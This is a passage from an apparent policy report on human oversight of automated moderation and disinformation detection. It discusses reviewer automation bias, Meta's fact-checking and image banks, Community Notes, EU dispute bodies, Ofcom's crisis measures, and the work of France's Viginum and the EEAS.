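Engineers can program a classifier to show why it flagged a post, for example by highlighting the words that raised the score. The evidence is mixed on whether this helps reviewers notice bad reasons. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The EDPS also cites research from 2023 suggesting that explanations can reduce overreliance, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

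Both findings could be true if explanations help when they make mistakes easier to spot, but do harm when they only make the verdict sound reasonable. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) reports an experiment on detecting deception, a task closer to disinformation work, in which people did slightly better when the AI gave its explanation without its verdict. A moderator could similarly see the suspicious passage, or two accounts' matching posts side by side, without the classifier's score.

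These experiments are all fairly old. Language models can now write a fluent, specific argument for a wrong flag, which may mislead reviewers more than highlighted words did. They can also link to records, which is probably safer because the reviewer has to open the link instead of simply agreeing with a paragraph.

### Judging before seeing the score

Having reviewers decide before they see the score has the most direct experimental support of the designs considered here. Green cites experiments in which prompting people in this way improved the combined performance of people and algorithms, and calls the approach promising. The EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent, and adds that comparing a reviewer's first and final answers can reveal automation bias.

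Hiding the software's score until reviewers have given their own answer isn't a complete remedy. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered before they received any advice, and some still changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Hiding the score also achieves little if the queue contains only flagged posts, because reviewers then know that the software found every one suspicious. A platform could mix in posts that the software didn't flag. If those made up half the queue, the work would double, so this makes more sense for account suspensions than for labels.

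### Two independent reviewers

The EDPS describes two ways for a second person to check a decision. The second reviewer can confirm or challenge the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing what the other decided. The EDPS argues that separate judgements reduce the influence of the first opinion. Its checklist recommends that more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, with a documented procedure for resolving disagreements. The argument for separate judgements is plausible, but neither document gives a measured effect.

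How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 10% of flags on legitimate posts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve about 1% of those flags. If half of each reviewer's mistakes come from posts that mislead both of them, perhaps because of the same bad translation, both will approve about 5%. Seeing the same high classifier score can also lead both reviewers to the same mistake, so the institution should hide the score from at least one of them. It should also give them different translators if neither speaks the language of the post.

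### Seeded test items

Reviewers who rarely see a wrong flag may stop looking for one. Airport screeners face a similar problem because most bags are harmless. Some X-ray systems therefore insert images of fictional threats at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they spotted each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, but doesn't report how much the tests improve performance.

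A disinformation team could test its reviewers by adding lawful posts with falsely high scores, and known disinformation with falsely low ones, to the review queue. It would need enough test posts to distinguish skill from luck. A reviewer who misses one wrong flag in five has about an 11% chance of catching all of them in a test of ten, and about a 1% chance in a test of 20. The software must also keep track of which items are tests, so that a reviewer who approves a wrong flag on one doesn't remove a real person's post.

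Seeding works best for categories with many settled cases, such as old false claims. It is harder for state attribution, because there are few confirmed cases and experienced analysts may recognise them.

### Tracking how often reviewers overrule

The EDPS advises institutions to record and analyse every override. These records can show when approval has become a formality, though keeping them doesn't make anyone a better reviewer. The EDPS reports that an external audit found Spanish police followed VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

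Reviewers may often agree with a classifier only because it is usually right, so an auditor needs to compare how often they overrule it with an independent estimate of how often its flags are wrong. If 91% of flags are correct, good reviewers should overrule about 9%. If only 8% are correct, reviewers who overrule half are approving far too many.

A reviewer can overrule flags at the expected rate and still judge them poorly. Suppose 100 flags include 10 wrong ones, and two reviewers each overrule 10. One overrules nine wrong flags and one correct one, while the other overrules one wrong flag and nine correct ones, about what she would get by choosing at random. Their override rates are identical, so the institution needs seeded items or a separate audit to tell them apart. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because staff could meet it by overruling flags at random.

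Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities. For disinformation, an auditor could compare override rates across languages, dialects and political views. If moderators overrule 20% of flags on government supporters and 5% of flags on government critics, the software may make more mistakes about supporters, or the moderators may be more lenient towards them. A blind review of a sample from each group would help show which explanation is right.

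### When the remit is wrong

None of these designs helps if the rules require reviewers to flag lawful criticism. For example, an election authority might want to find posts that "undermine confidence in the vote", and a voter might accurately report that her polling station opened two hours late. Two independent reviewers who meet every condition above could confirm the delay and still approve the flag. Both would also score well on seeded items written to the same rule.

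Green similarly concludes that when an algorithm's purpose violates people's rights, reviewers couldn't prevent the harm even if they caught every inaccurate result. Their good work would also make it harder to argue against using the system at all. The EDPS says that authorities should prohibit such systems instead of relying on reviewers to repair the damage.

Reviewers may not object to an unfair remit. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some participants received recommendations from AI designed to reduce bias, and others from AI that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

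An institution can make objections easier to record. The review form could let staff mark a flag as correct under the rule but add that the rule shouldn't cover the post. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends giving staff "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. An official whose critics are being flagged shouldn't decide on these objections.

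## Review arrangements on online platforms

On a large platform, people review a flagged post at only a few points, if at all, and software handles the rest. The harm from a mistake depends on where those points are in the process and how many users can see the post before a person reviews it.

### One post from flag to dispute

Suppose a Facebook user in Spain correctly posts that her regional government has halved its ambulance budget, but a minister has denied it. According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, Facebook's classifier for false news predicts how likely a fact-checker would be to call the post false, using signals such as whether the page has shared false stories before and whether commenters express disbelief. This prediction determines whether the post goes to one of the outside fact-checking organisations that work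 with Meta.

The post keeps its normal reach while it awaits review. Meta used to demote posts at this stage, but in August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said it would stop. He regretted that the company had temporarily limited the reach of stories about Hunter Biden's laptop because it feared they came from a Russian hack. The new policy protects the post about ambulances, but it lets a hoax spread until somebody has checked it.

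Suppose the fact-checker trusts the minister's denial and rates the post false. Facebook then labels it, demotes it and notifies the user, who can complain to Meta. If Meta rejects the complaint, she can go to an outside dispute body certified under the Digital Services Act. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, has accepted disputes about demotions only since March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its decisions took 65 days on average across all types of dispute, and platforms don't have to follow them.

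The next table compares her post with one that software removes without review.

| Stage | Post sent to a fact-checker | Post that software removes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and queue | Software selects it; normal reach | Software selects it; normal reach until removal |
| Decision | A person rates it; reduced reach if "false" | Software decides; no reach |
| Complaint to the platform | Staff must supervise the decision; reach stays reduced | Staff must supervise the decision; no reach |
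| Outside dispute | A person reviews it if the platform supplies the content; reach stays reduced | The same; no reach |
| After the dispute | Normal reach if the platform accepts a decision for the user | The same |

A person who reports a harmful post may never reach a human reviewer. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram user who reported an AI-generated image of an Indian woman as pornography. Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Oversight Board selected the case. The complaint was about sexual content, but a report about a faked political video could presumably expire the same way if the queue were too long.

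### One human ruling and its copies

When a fact-checker rates a post, software finds copies of it and treats them the same way. This probably accounts for many of the roughly 7 million demotions that Facebook made automatically in the EU under "Fact-Checked Misinformation" in the first half of 2025. If the fact-checker was wrong about the ambulance budget, the error affects everyone who shared the same post, and each of them may have to complain separately.

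Meta uses a similar method for images. When a reviewer decides that an image breaks the company's rules, staff can add it to a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of digital fingerprints. Software compares new uploads with the fingerprints and removes the matches. Staff can also set a bank to search posts already on the platform, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

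In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, based on the crest of the national police, of three officers beating a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations because it matched an entry in an image bank. The user appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal under its policy on violence and incitement, although the cartoon broke neither policy.

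According to the Oversight Board, 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so the software kept removing other copies. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the case reached the Board.

Reviewers decided most of those appeals correctly, but the arrangement still failed because nothing connected their decisions to the bank. Meta has since described a possible fix, an "appeals circuit breaker". After a few successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful ones is high enough, the software stops acting on that group of images until someone reviews them again. Had the software stopped after five successful appeals in the Colombian case, about 200 people might not have needed to appeal. An influence operation would find the circuit breaker hard to abuse, since filing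 thousands of appeals achieves nothing unless reviewers grant some of them.

Meta said in 2023 that some teams running its image banks had adopted measures like this and that it expected more to follow. Some established banks identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. The company also keeps "ignore" banks of images that reviewers have cleared, so a correct ruling can protect later copies.

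The Oversight Board also asked Meta to publish how often it puts images in banks by mistake, for each policy. Meta refused, arguing that figures for single banks could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about how to read the figures, but in the Colombian case the later steps corrected individual posts and left the underlying error in place for months or longer. CDT (2022), a US civil liberties and technology group, had told the Board that Meta disclosed little about the bank. For example, it was unclear whether the bank included fingerprints from a database that several companies share. If companies share a mistaken fingerprint, an appeal to one of them won't necessarily correct the error at the others.

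### Extra review for prominent accounts

Under its cross-check programme, Meta has given posts by some politicians, celebrities, business partners and news organisations additional human review before removing them. There is a reasonable case for this, because wrongly removing a minister's post or a newspaper's article deprives many readers of it, and users report such accounts so often that even a low error rate would produce frequent mistakes.

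The Oversight Board reviewed cross-check in 2022 and found that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. The posts usually stayed up in the meantime. If a post gets half its views in six hours, as assumed earlier, nearly everyone who would ever see a false claim would have seen it before a decision was made. The Board also concluded that the programme served Meta's business interests more directly than its human-rights commitments.

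A large audience makes both kinds of error more harmful, which justifies faster and more careful review but not leaving the post up longer. For the most severe violations, the Board wanted Meta to hide the post while reviewers considered it. That would be risky for political claims, since a flag could then keep a candidate's post hidden for several days. A short deadline for review would better protect both the candidate and her audience.

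### Meta's changes since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States, stop scanning new posts for most violations and require greater confidence before demoting posts. It also said it would end most demotions based on a prediction that a post might break a rule. Meta said it was making these changes because its systems made too many mistakes and limited too much legitimate speech. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

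Critics saw a political motive, and Platformer described the changes as an attempt to win favour with the incoming Trump administration. The changes could have been sensible whatever the motive, and some groups with no such interest supported part of the reasoning. EFF (2025), a US digital-rights organisation, welcomed the admission that automated moderation had caused mistakes, but it also defended fact-checking as one way to answer misinformation without censoring it.

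Raising the threshold makes the software act on fewer posts, which reduces false positives but lets more violations through, whereas ending fact-checking removed the people whose rulings the software had been extending. Platformer, citing an internal document and unnamed sources, reported that Meta also told the teams that rank posts in the United States to stop penalising misinformation. The company's analyses had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Meta declined to comment, so the figure is hard to assess. It also doesn't show how many true stories lost reach.

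Meta later said that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, and by August 2025 it put the reduction at more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). The number of mistakes can fall without decisions becoming more accurate if a platform removes fewer posts. For example, if 15 of every 100 removals are wrong, a platform that went from removing 100 posts to removing 25 with the same software would make only three or four mistakes. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation in Lebanon, made this criticism of the earlier figure, attributing the reduction partly to Meta looking for fewer violations. Meta answers that the prevalence of violating content stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas. However, its prevalence figures don't cover false claims that break no other rule, which were the claims the fact-checkers had dealt with.

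Precision is more informative because it doesn't improve automatically when a platform removes less. By Meta's estimates, about one removal in ten was still wrong in the third quarter of 2025. That is at the better end of its estimate for December 2024, so precision may have improved only modestly, although the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* (Nightingale) reports Meta's counts for the third quarter of 2025 as over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, about 570,000 a day in total.

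In 2026 Meta began to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement, though people will still decide appeals over disabled accounts. It has also started using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content on its platforms, and will include the results in future reports. If the enforcement and measurement systems make the same mistakes, the published figures could improve while the errors continue. Readers also won't be able to tell whether a change in prevalence comes from users' behaviour or from the new method, unless Meta has people label part of the same sample and publishes both results.

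### Volunteers as reviewers

In the United States, Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers from opposing sides have to rate them as helpful before they appear. A wrong note usually does little harm to the speaker, so missing and late notes are the bigger weakness.

Over four years, only 13.55% of X posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, and helpful notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026). Another study in the review estimated that a note reduces later reposts by about 46%, with a slightly larger effect in the first 12 hours and almost none after 47 hours. At the decay rate used above, a post has had about 95% of its views after 26 hours, so even an effective note arrives too late for most readers.

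The requirement for agreement blocks some notes that are wrong or unnecessary, but it also blocks good ones. In simulations the same review describes, the system suppressed over 40% of helpful notes. If 5% to 20% of raters coordinated, they could suppress all the helpful notes on a particular kind of content. An influence operation could therefore protect its posts by signing up its members as raters.

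Wack and colleagues tested whether raters also avoid difficult work. They asked 382 survey participants to judge how plausible and how hard to check the claims were in about 2,250 posts about vaccines that had received proposed notes over 18 months. Notes on claims that seemed harder to check were significantly less likely to become public. The researchers think raters, who can skip any note, skip those that require effort. If so, the system works best on absurd claims that few readers would have believed.

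This is a correlation in one subject area, and there are other possible explanations. Raters may hesitate over a difficult claim because the evidence is uncertain, in which case publishing no note could be the right result. The researchers used a language model to fact-check the claims, partly to help rule out such explanations, but the same claims could be difficult for the model too. The result is still a good reason to assign hard claims to particular people rather than wait for volunteers to choose them. Platforms can assign claims to professional fact-checkers, an advantage Meta gave up in the United States.

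Since 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI programs, while leaving the ratings to people. This keeps a human decision before publication and could shorten the time needed to write a note, but it doesn't add raters. Suppose volunteers can properly rate 1,000 notes a day and people write 2,000. If AI adds another 2,000, the share of notes that get enough ratings falls from a half to a quarter, and the number published rises only if the AI's notes are better or easier to judge. An AI program could make its notes easier to judge by linking to the exact table or paragraph that contradicts the post. It could also write a confident note with a subtle error that raters on both sides accept, especially if they are rating with little effort.

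Politics affects how people write notes as well as how they rate them. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) had 432 Americans each write a note on a political post, then paired them to agree on a joint version over chat. In only some pairs did the partners learn each other's party. Experts rated the notes from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 2.9 for individual notes to 3.4 for joint ones.

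Pairs who didn't know each other's party improved by 0.76 points, compared with 0.16 for pairs who did, and raters from both parties saw the same pattern. Telling people their partner's party seems to have removed most of the benefit of working together, even when both belonged to the same party. Everyone wrote the joint note second, so some of the improvement may have come from having another try, but that can't explain the difference between the two groups because both followed the same order.

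The experiment also found that mixed pairs improved more than Republican pairs on posts from Republican accounts, but team composition made no clear difference on posts from Democratic accounts. That result is less certain because it comes from a small subgroup. The study didn't test X's live system, in which people write notes alone. For a platform that has moderators discuss difficult political posts in pairs, the results suggest keeping their affiliations out of the discussion. But even the joint notes scored poorly, so two untrained volunteers can't replace someone who knows the subject.

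### Appeals and disputes in the EU

EU users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents this as a success for the law. The reversals gave a great many users back a post or an account. But the 30% covers only contested decisions, and nobody knows how many of the others were also wrong, so it can't be used as the platforms' overall error rate.

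The European Commission reports that outside dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they had closed. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) also gives the 52% figure, but its wording implies that the figure covers the law's first two years rather than those six months.

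A platform could have half its disputed decisions overturned and still be right almost all the time. Suppose it removes a million posts and 20,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 2%. If one in 100 wrongly treated users goes to a dispute body, and one in 5,000 of the others does, the body will receive 200 justified complaints and 196 unjustified ones, and will overturn about 51% of the decisions. A platform that is often wrong could also have few of its disputed decisions overturned, if most people with a good case have never heard of dispute bodies and the few who complain are mainly persistent rule-breakers.

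Organisations that submit cases in bulk make the sample even less typical. Hughes (2026) writes in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that three organisations working against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, which he runs. The Centre reviewed about 2,100 disputes over content that platforms had left up, so almost half may have come from these three. The organisations were looking for posts that platforms had wrongly failed to remove, and they won 68% of the time. This result is useful for finding a fault in moderation but is weak evidence about posts in general.

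Dispute bodies also decide many cases against platforms without judging the post. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In the rest, it examined the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. With default decisions included, the share would be 88%. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found for complainants in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Two of the paper's writers work for User Rights. The Commission didn't say whether its 52% includes default decisions.

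Appeals Centre Europe examined 310 disputes over alleged misinformation that platforms had left up and overturned 96 of the decisions, or 31%, compared with 70% for hate speech. It seems to have upheld all 12 removals for misinformation that it examined, but 12 cases are far too few to show that such removals are usually right. The Centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, so it can uphold a decision to leave a falsehood up simply because no rule prohibited it.

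In one dispute, a media development organisation complained about a TikTok video in which somebody had used AI to replace a newsreader's words about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The Centre decided in March 2026 or soon afterwards that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. Compliance varies widely between platforms. According to Eder and colleagues, TikTok handled content in line with User Rights' decisions in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta did so in around 13%.

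Outside review is weakest for account suspensions, even though a person's livelihood may depend on the account. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but obtained the content it needed for fewer than 150, and overturned about a third of those. Other users got a default decision in their favour, but in many cases their accounts stayed suspended. The Centre says that some platforms claim they can't find the content. If a platform really has no record of why it suspended someone, its own staff can't have reviewed the decision properly either.

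### Review in an emergency

Platforms have to choose which errors they prefer when posts arrive faster than people can read them. In 2020, when the pandemic left YouTube short of moderators, it let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice the usual number. Users appealed around 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed about half of those, compared with about 25% in the previous three months.

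The rise in successful appeals strongly suggests that the software made more mistakes alone than software and people usually made together, but it doesn't establish the error rate. YouTube restored only about 1.4% of the removed videos on appeal, and users never contested about 97% of the removals. YouTube generally didn't issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to suspension, for videos that no person had reviewed. This limited the damage from each mistake, and platforms could do the same in any emergency. By September 2020 YouTube was returning more decisions to people.

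*Crisis response protocol* (2026), published in June by the UK regulator Ofcom, recommends that certain services prepare a written plan and a response team for a crisis. Ofcom defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers the public in the UK and is linked to a surge in particular kinds of illegal content or content harmful to children. It cites the riots that followed the 2024 attack in Southport. Ofcom also recommends that large services open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them during a crisis. The measures need to go through Parliament before they take effect.

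The plan covers foreign interference, terrorism, hate and several other offences. It covers misinformation only if it is illegal or harmful to children. A false rumour about an attacker's identity could therefore fall under the plan if agents of a foreign state spread it, but not if a resident repeats it in good faith and breaks no law. Reviewers need time to tell these cases apart, and they have the least time during a crisis.

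Ofcom acknowledges that a platform might respond by putting speed before accuracy, which would lead to more wrongful removals, possibly of political speech and journalism. It says this approach is "not recommended", but it also considers a higher risk of false positives during a crisis "likely to be proportionate", given the danger to the public and the rarity of such events. Platforms can rely on the second statement if they remove too much, but have no equivalent reassurance if they remove too little.

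Under Ofcom's crisis response measures, each company decides whether there is a crisis on its service, and companies may meet their legal duties in other ways. *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes* (Antoniou, 2026) agrees that Ofcom gains no power to declare a crisis. Some respondents to the consultation feared that the measures would give Ofcom or the government emergency powers over speech. The measures do not formally do this, but the critics had some reason to worry about official influence. A government minister can direct Ofcom to require a public statement from platforms about a threat, and platforms should then take that notice into account when they decide whether a crisis exists. Together with messages from the police, this could put considerable pressure on a company to remove posts quickly, even if nobody orders it to.

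Ofcom could have reduced this risk by requiring people to recheck removals afterwards. Its measures require a review when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first. In that review, the company records its key decisions and assesses whether the plan still works. But Ofcom only suggests that the company measure the accuracy of the systems it used, and the company doesn't have to publish the results or send them to Ofcom unless asked. Ofcom also expects companies to move existing moderators to the crisis instead of hiring more, so other queues may grow longer. A company could repair its mistakes by keeping a list of everything its software removed during the crisis, having people review a random sample as soon as the pressure eases, and restoring whole groups of posts where the sample shows a pattern of errors.

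## Review arrangements in governments and before a state is named

Platforms mostly review flags to decide whether to remove a post. Government units that search for foreign influence operations seldom remove posts themselves. Their staff decide whose posts to collect, whether the evidence indicates foreign involvement, how firmly to say so, and whether to tell the public.

France has a dedicated unit for this, Viginum. The EU relies on its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Canada has a panel of senior officials that sits during elections, and Sweden has a Psychological Defence Agency.

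| | France | EU | Canada, during elections | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material analysts use | Public posts only | Mainly public sources | Public posts and secret intelligence | Public sources and other agencies' reports |
| Domestic speakers | Outside the remit | Outside the remit unless they act for a foreign state | Foreign interference comes first, but the rules also cover domestic interference | Outside the remit |
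| Who confirms a finding | Viginum's analysts, with intelligence services if a state may be responsible | EEAS analysts | A task force of four agencies | The agency's analysts |
| Who decides to publish | Usually the foreign ministry and Viginum's parent body | The EEAS | The panel, or the task force for lesser incidents | The agency |
| Threshold | Four legal criteria | A grade for the link to a state | A threat to a free and fair election | Foreign, misleading and harmful to Sweden |
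| Outside checks | Data regulator and ethics committee | EU auditors and data-protection supervisor | Security review bodies and an evaluation after each election | Parliamentary ombudsman |

### France's Viginum

France created Viginum by a decree of 13 July 2021. It belongs to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and it had 65 full-time posts in May 2026. A second decree, in December 2021, allowed it to process personal data automatically. France's highest administrative court and its data regulator, the CNIL, reviewed that decree before the government issued it, according to Confrontations Europe (2024).

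Viginum may pursue an operation only if it meets four criteria, which its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, described to MPs in a hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026). The operation must involve a foreign actor, directly or indirectly, use manifestly inaccurate or misleading content, deliberately spread that content on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. A French citizen who sincerely shares a false claim fails at least two of these criteria. A Russian network that spreads only true stories may not meet the criterion on content, although the EU could still call its activity FIMI.

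Dhiver also said that Viginum pays little attention to content, because a state service shouldn't decide what is true or false. This is hard to reconcile with a criterion about inaccurate content. Analysts presumably start from accounts, domain names and posting patterns, then check that the material is plainly wrong or misleading. The word "manifestly" should exclude disputed claims, but somebody still has to decide which claims are disputed. In the earlier example, the nurse whose accurate post a health ministry denied would depend on that person's judgement.

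Until early 2026, Viginum could collect data only from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month in France. Its activity report for 2024, Viginum (2025), lists 16 such platforms, including Facebook and the gaming forum Jeuxvideo.com. Analysts could not collect private messages or posts in closed groups, could not use facial or voice recognition, and had to delete the data within four months.

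The government then merged the two decrees and dropped the five-million threshold, with the CNIL's agreement. Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN, explained in April that some operations begin on very small platforms, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026). Viginum may also keep data slightly longer, so that its analysts can recognise infrastructure that foreign actors build to last. Both changes should help Viginum miss fewer operations, but they also let the state hold more data about people uninvolved in any operation. Roche described the newly covered platforms as smaller and more closed, whereas Dhiver said a month later that Viginum uses only publicly accessible content. Both descriptions could fit a forum that anyone can join by registering, but probably not a group that vets its members.

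When MPs asked about French people who relay foreign material, Dhiver said that French actors are outside Viginum's remit. This protects citizens from an official finding against them, but protects them less from having their posts collected. To find out who first posted a false story, analysts may have to gather posts by French users who repeated it, and software can't reliably tell a user's nationality from a post.

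An ethics and scientific committee follows Viginum's work. At the end of 2024 its eight members included a judge of the highest administrative court as chairman, two journalists, a diplomat and a computer scientist. The committee receives every analysis Viginum writes, can make recommendations, and publishes an annual report. The 2026 decree extended its role to day-to-day supervision, including supervision of data collection. The committee now also publishes an opinion on Viginum's activity report.

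Few detection units give outsiders that much access to unpublished findings. But the committee is attached to the SGDSN, which runs Viginum, and it can make recommendations but can't stop publication. It also sat alongside Viginum in the network of officials that protected the 2026 municipal elections. An auditor who helps decide how to respond to an operation can't later assess that decision with complete independence.

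In 2024 Viginum detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. Its analysts didn't link the other 85, about a third, so they evidently don't treat every fake network as foreign. The figures don't show how many of the 174 links were correct. The committee already has the analyses, so it could ask an outside investigator to re-examine a random sample of them and publish the result.

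Viginum's software detects automated accounts and images probably generated by AI, and groups posts that have been copied, reworded or translated. Viginum published the code for some of its tools, which lets other researchers test them. Dhiver told MPs that human expertise matters more than the technology, because analysts have to reconstruct a chain of evidence from small clues.

Viginum is also testing VIGISCORE, a method for estimating how much effect an operation might have. It combines the techniques used, the spread across platforms and communities, and the political context. It leaves out view and like counts because Viginum can't verify the platforms' figures. VIGISCORE helps to estimate S, the harm of staying silent, in the earlier formula for accusing a state. A high score is a reason to respond quickly, but it isn't evidence of who ran the operation.

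### From technical links to a named state

Viginum does part of what it calls technical imputation, which means tracing an operation to particular accounts, equipment or companies. Dhiver said attributing an operation to a state is outside Viginum's remit. Viginum shares its evidence with other parts of the government, including intelligence services that can use methods it can't, and the foreign ministry usually makes any public accusation.

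The cases below, from Viginum's 2024 report and Dhiver's evidence to MPs, show how far its findings go.

| Operation | What Viginum found | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Portal Kombat, 193 pro-Russian news sites | TigerWeb, a company in Crimea, created and ran the sites | Who commissioned them |
| Matriochka, fake reports aimed at fact-checkers | Coordinated accounts spread material that had first appeared on Russian-language Telegram channels | Who controlled the accounts |
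| New Caledonia, false claims about police killings | Some accounts had links to Azerbaijani actors, including the ruling party | Whether the party or the government gave an order |
| Baku Initiative Group, campaigns on French overseas territories | The group had a direct link to the Azerbaijani state | Who ordered each campaign |
| French municipal elections, 2026 | A private company based in Israel ran the operation | The client, and the client's country |

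The evidence in the two Azerbaijani cases differs in strength. In May 2024, 1,686 accounts on X posted 5,187 messages accusing French police of deadly violence against protesters in New Caledonia. Viginum connected accounts to Azerbaijan through flags, stated locations, mentions of the ruling party and an email address. An operator who wanted to blame Azerbaijan could imitate most of these signs. A more persuasive link is that some of the accounts had taken part in an earlier campaign against the Paris Olympics, although another operator could have run both campaigns.

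Viginum's evidence on the Baku Initiative Group was an Azerbaijani tax number, an address shared with a media company in Baku, and official recognition from Azerbaijan's president. These are much harder to fake. In December 2024, Viginum concluded that the group was an outlet for state propaganda. That may well be right, but it comes close to the attribution that Viginum is supposed to leave to others. France could therefore reasonably require the same approval for publishing a finding that names a government's own organisation as for making a formal accusation.

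France based its network for the 2026 municipal elections on Canadian principles. Officials from the SGDSN, Viginum, the interior ministry, the media regulator and other bodies began meeting in January, before any crisis, and met weekly from early February. During the campaign, Viginum detected websites and accounts that attacked the left-wing party La France insoumise and several of its candidates. The activity could be traced through open sources to an Israeli company, but no further.

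The wording matters because many readers could take "an Israeli company" to mean Israel. The company sells such operations, so its client could be in any country, including France. When an MP from the party asked whether the state could ever identify the client, Dhiver replied that the intelligence services had other means of investigating and that a public report was coming. The operation had reached few people, and disclosing it probably brought it more attention than it deserved. But without disclosure, the party would have had to guess who was attacking it.

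Foreign interference also needn't be political. In December 2025 an AI-generated video of a coup in France received over 17 million views on Facebook and TikTok. A young man in Burkina Faso had made it to advertise his video-making services. An analyst used to Russian operations might have suspected Moscow. Viginum counts such cases as interference for profit, which its first criterion allows because it covers foreign actors who aren't states. Its totals therefore include operations that no government was behind.

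The French foreign ministry uses a looser definition than Viginum's and also responds to hostile claims from authentic accounts that nobody has artificially amplified. For example, before a 2026 summit in Nairobi, it found posts in English-speaking Africa suggesting that France was planning coups. Keyword software helps staff find such material, and since September 2025 they have answered some of it through an account called French Response, often with irony.

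A public reply, like a label, leaves the original post up, so a low threshold for replying is easier to defend. But some people who share these suspicions about France will be sincere. The ministry can correct a claim without calling the person who made it an adversary, and a member of staff should decide whether a reply makes that accusation.

### Graded links in the EU

The EEAS often finds websites and accounts that repeatedly help a foreign state, but it can't prove who runs them. In its third annual threat report, published in March 2025, it graded these "channels" by their connection to the state.

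| Grade | Connection with the state | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Official | The state openly runs the channel | The channel belongs to a ministry or embassy |
| State-controlled | The state controls an openly identified outlet | Ownership, funding or editorial control |
| State-linked | The channel hides its connection | Technical or other evidence of a tie to the state or its contractors |
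| State-aligned | Analysts can't confirm a tie | The channel repeatedly acts in step with the state's network |

The grades let the EEAS publish a useful finding without claiming more than it knows. They also make its claims easier to challenge, since the owner of a site labelled "state-linked" can ask for evidence of the tie. Readers can see that "state-aligned" doesn't mean a government pays the site.

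The lowest grade carries the greatest risk for lawful speakers. An independent blogger who dislikes NATO may share the same articles as a Russian network every week, and software would find a strong and lasting association. Her lack of deception should distinguish her from the network, since she writes under her own name, runs one account and doesn't conceal who pays her. Without a test for deception, the grade could repeat the mistake the EEAS made with the three Dutch publishers, who had also published material that resembled a state's messages.

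A grade measures how close a channel is to the state, not how sure the analysts are. They might be almost certain that one channel is state-aligned but only moderately confident that another is state-linked. A careful report would give both the grade and the confidence, because readers may otherwise assume that higher grades are better established.

The EEAS's 2025 report covered 505 incidents involving about 38,000 channels. An error rate of only 1% would leave about 380 channels mislabeled. The EEAS could not investigate every channel as thoroughly as it would for a formal attribution, so it should focus its review on the channels it names publicly and those whose owners may be EU citizens.

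France wants monitoring to remain a national task. Dhiver said the EU's new centre for democratic resilience must not follow national debates or collect data about them. But France leads a European working group on common methods, and Viginum has published a joint report on Russian influence in Africa with international partners, including the EEAS. Partners in such work are most likely to catch errors if each brings its own evidence.

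### Canada's election protocol

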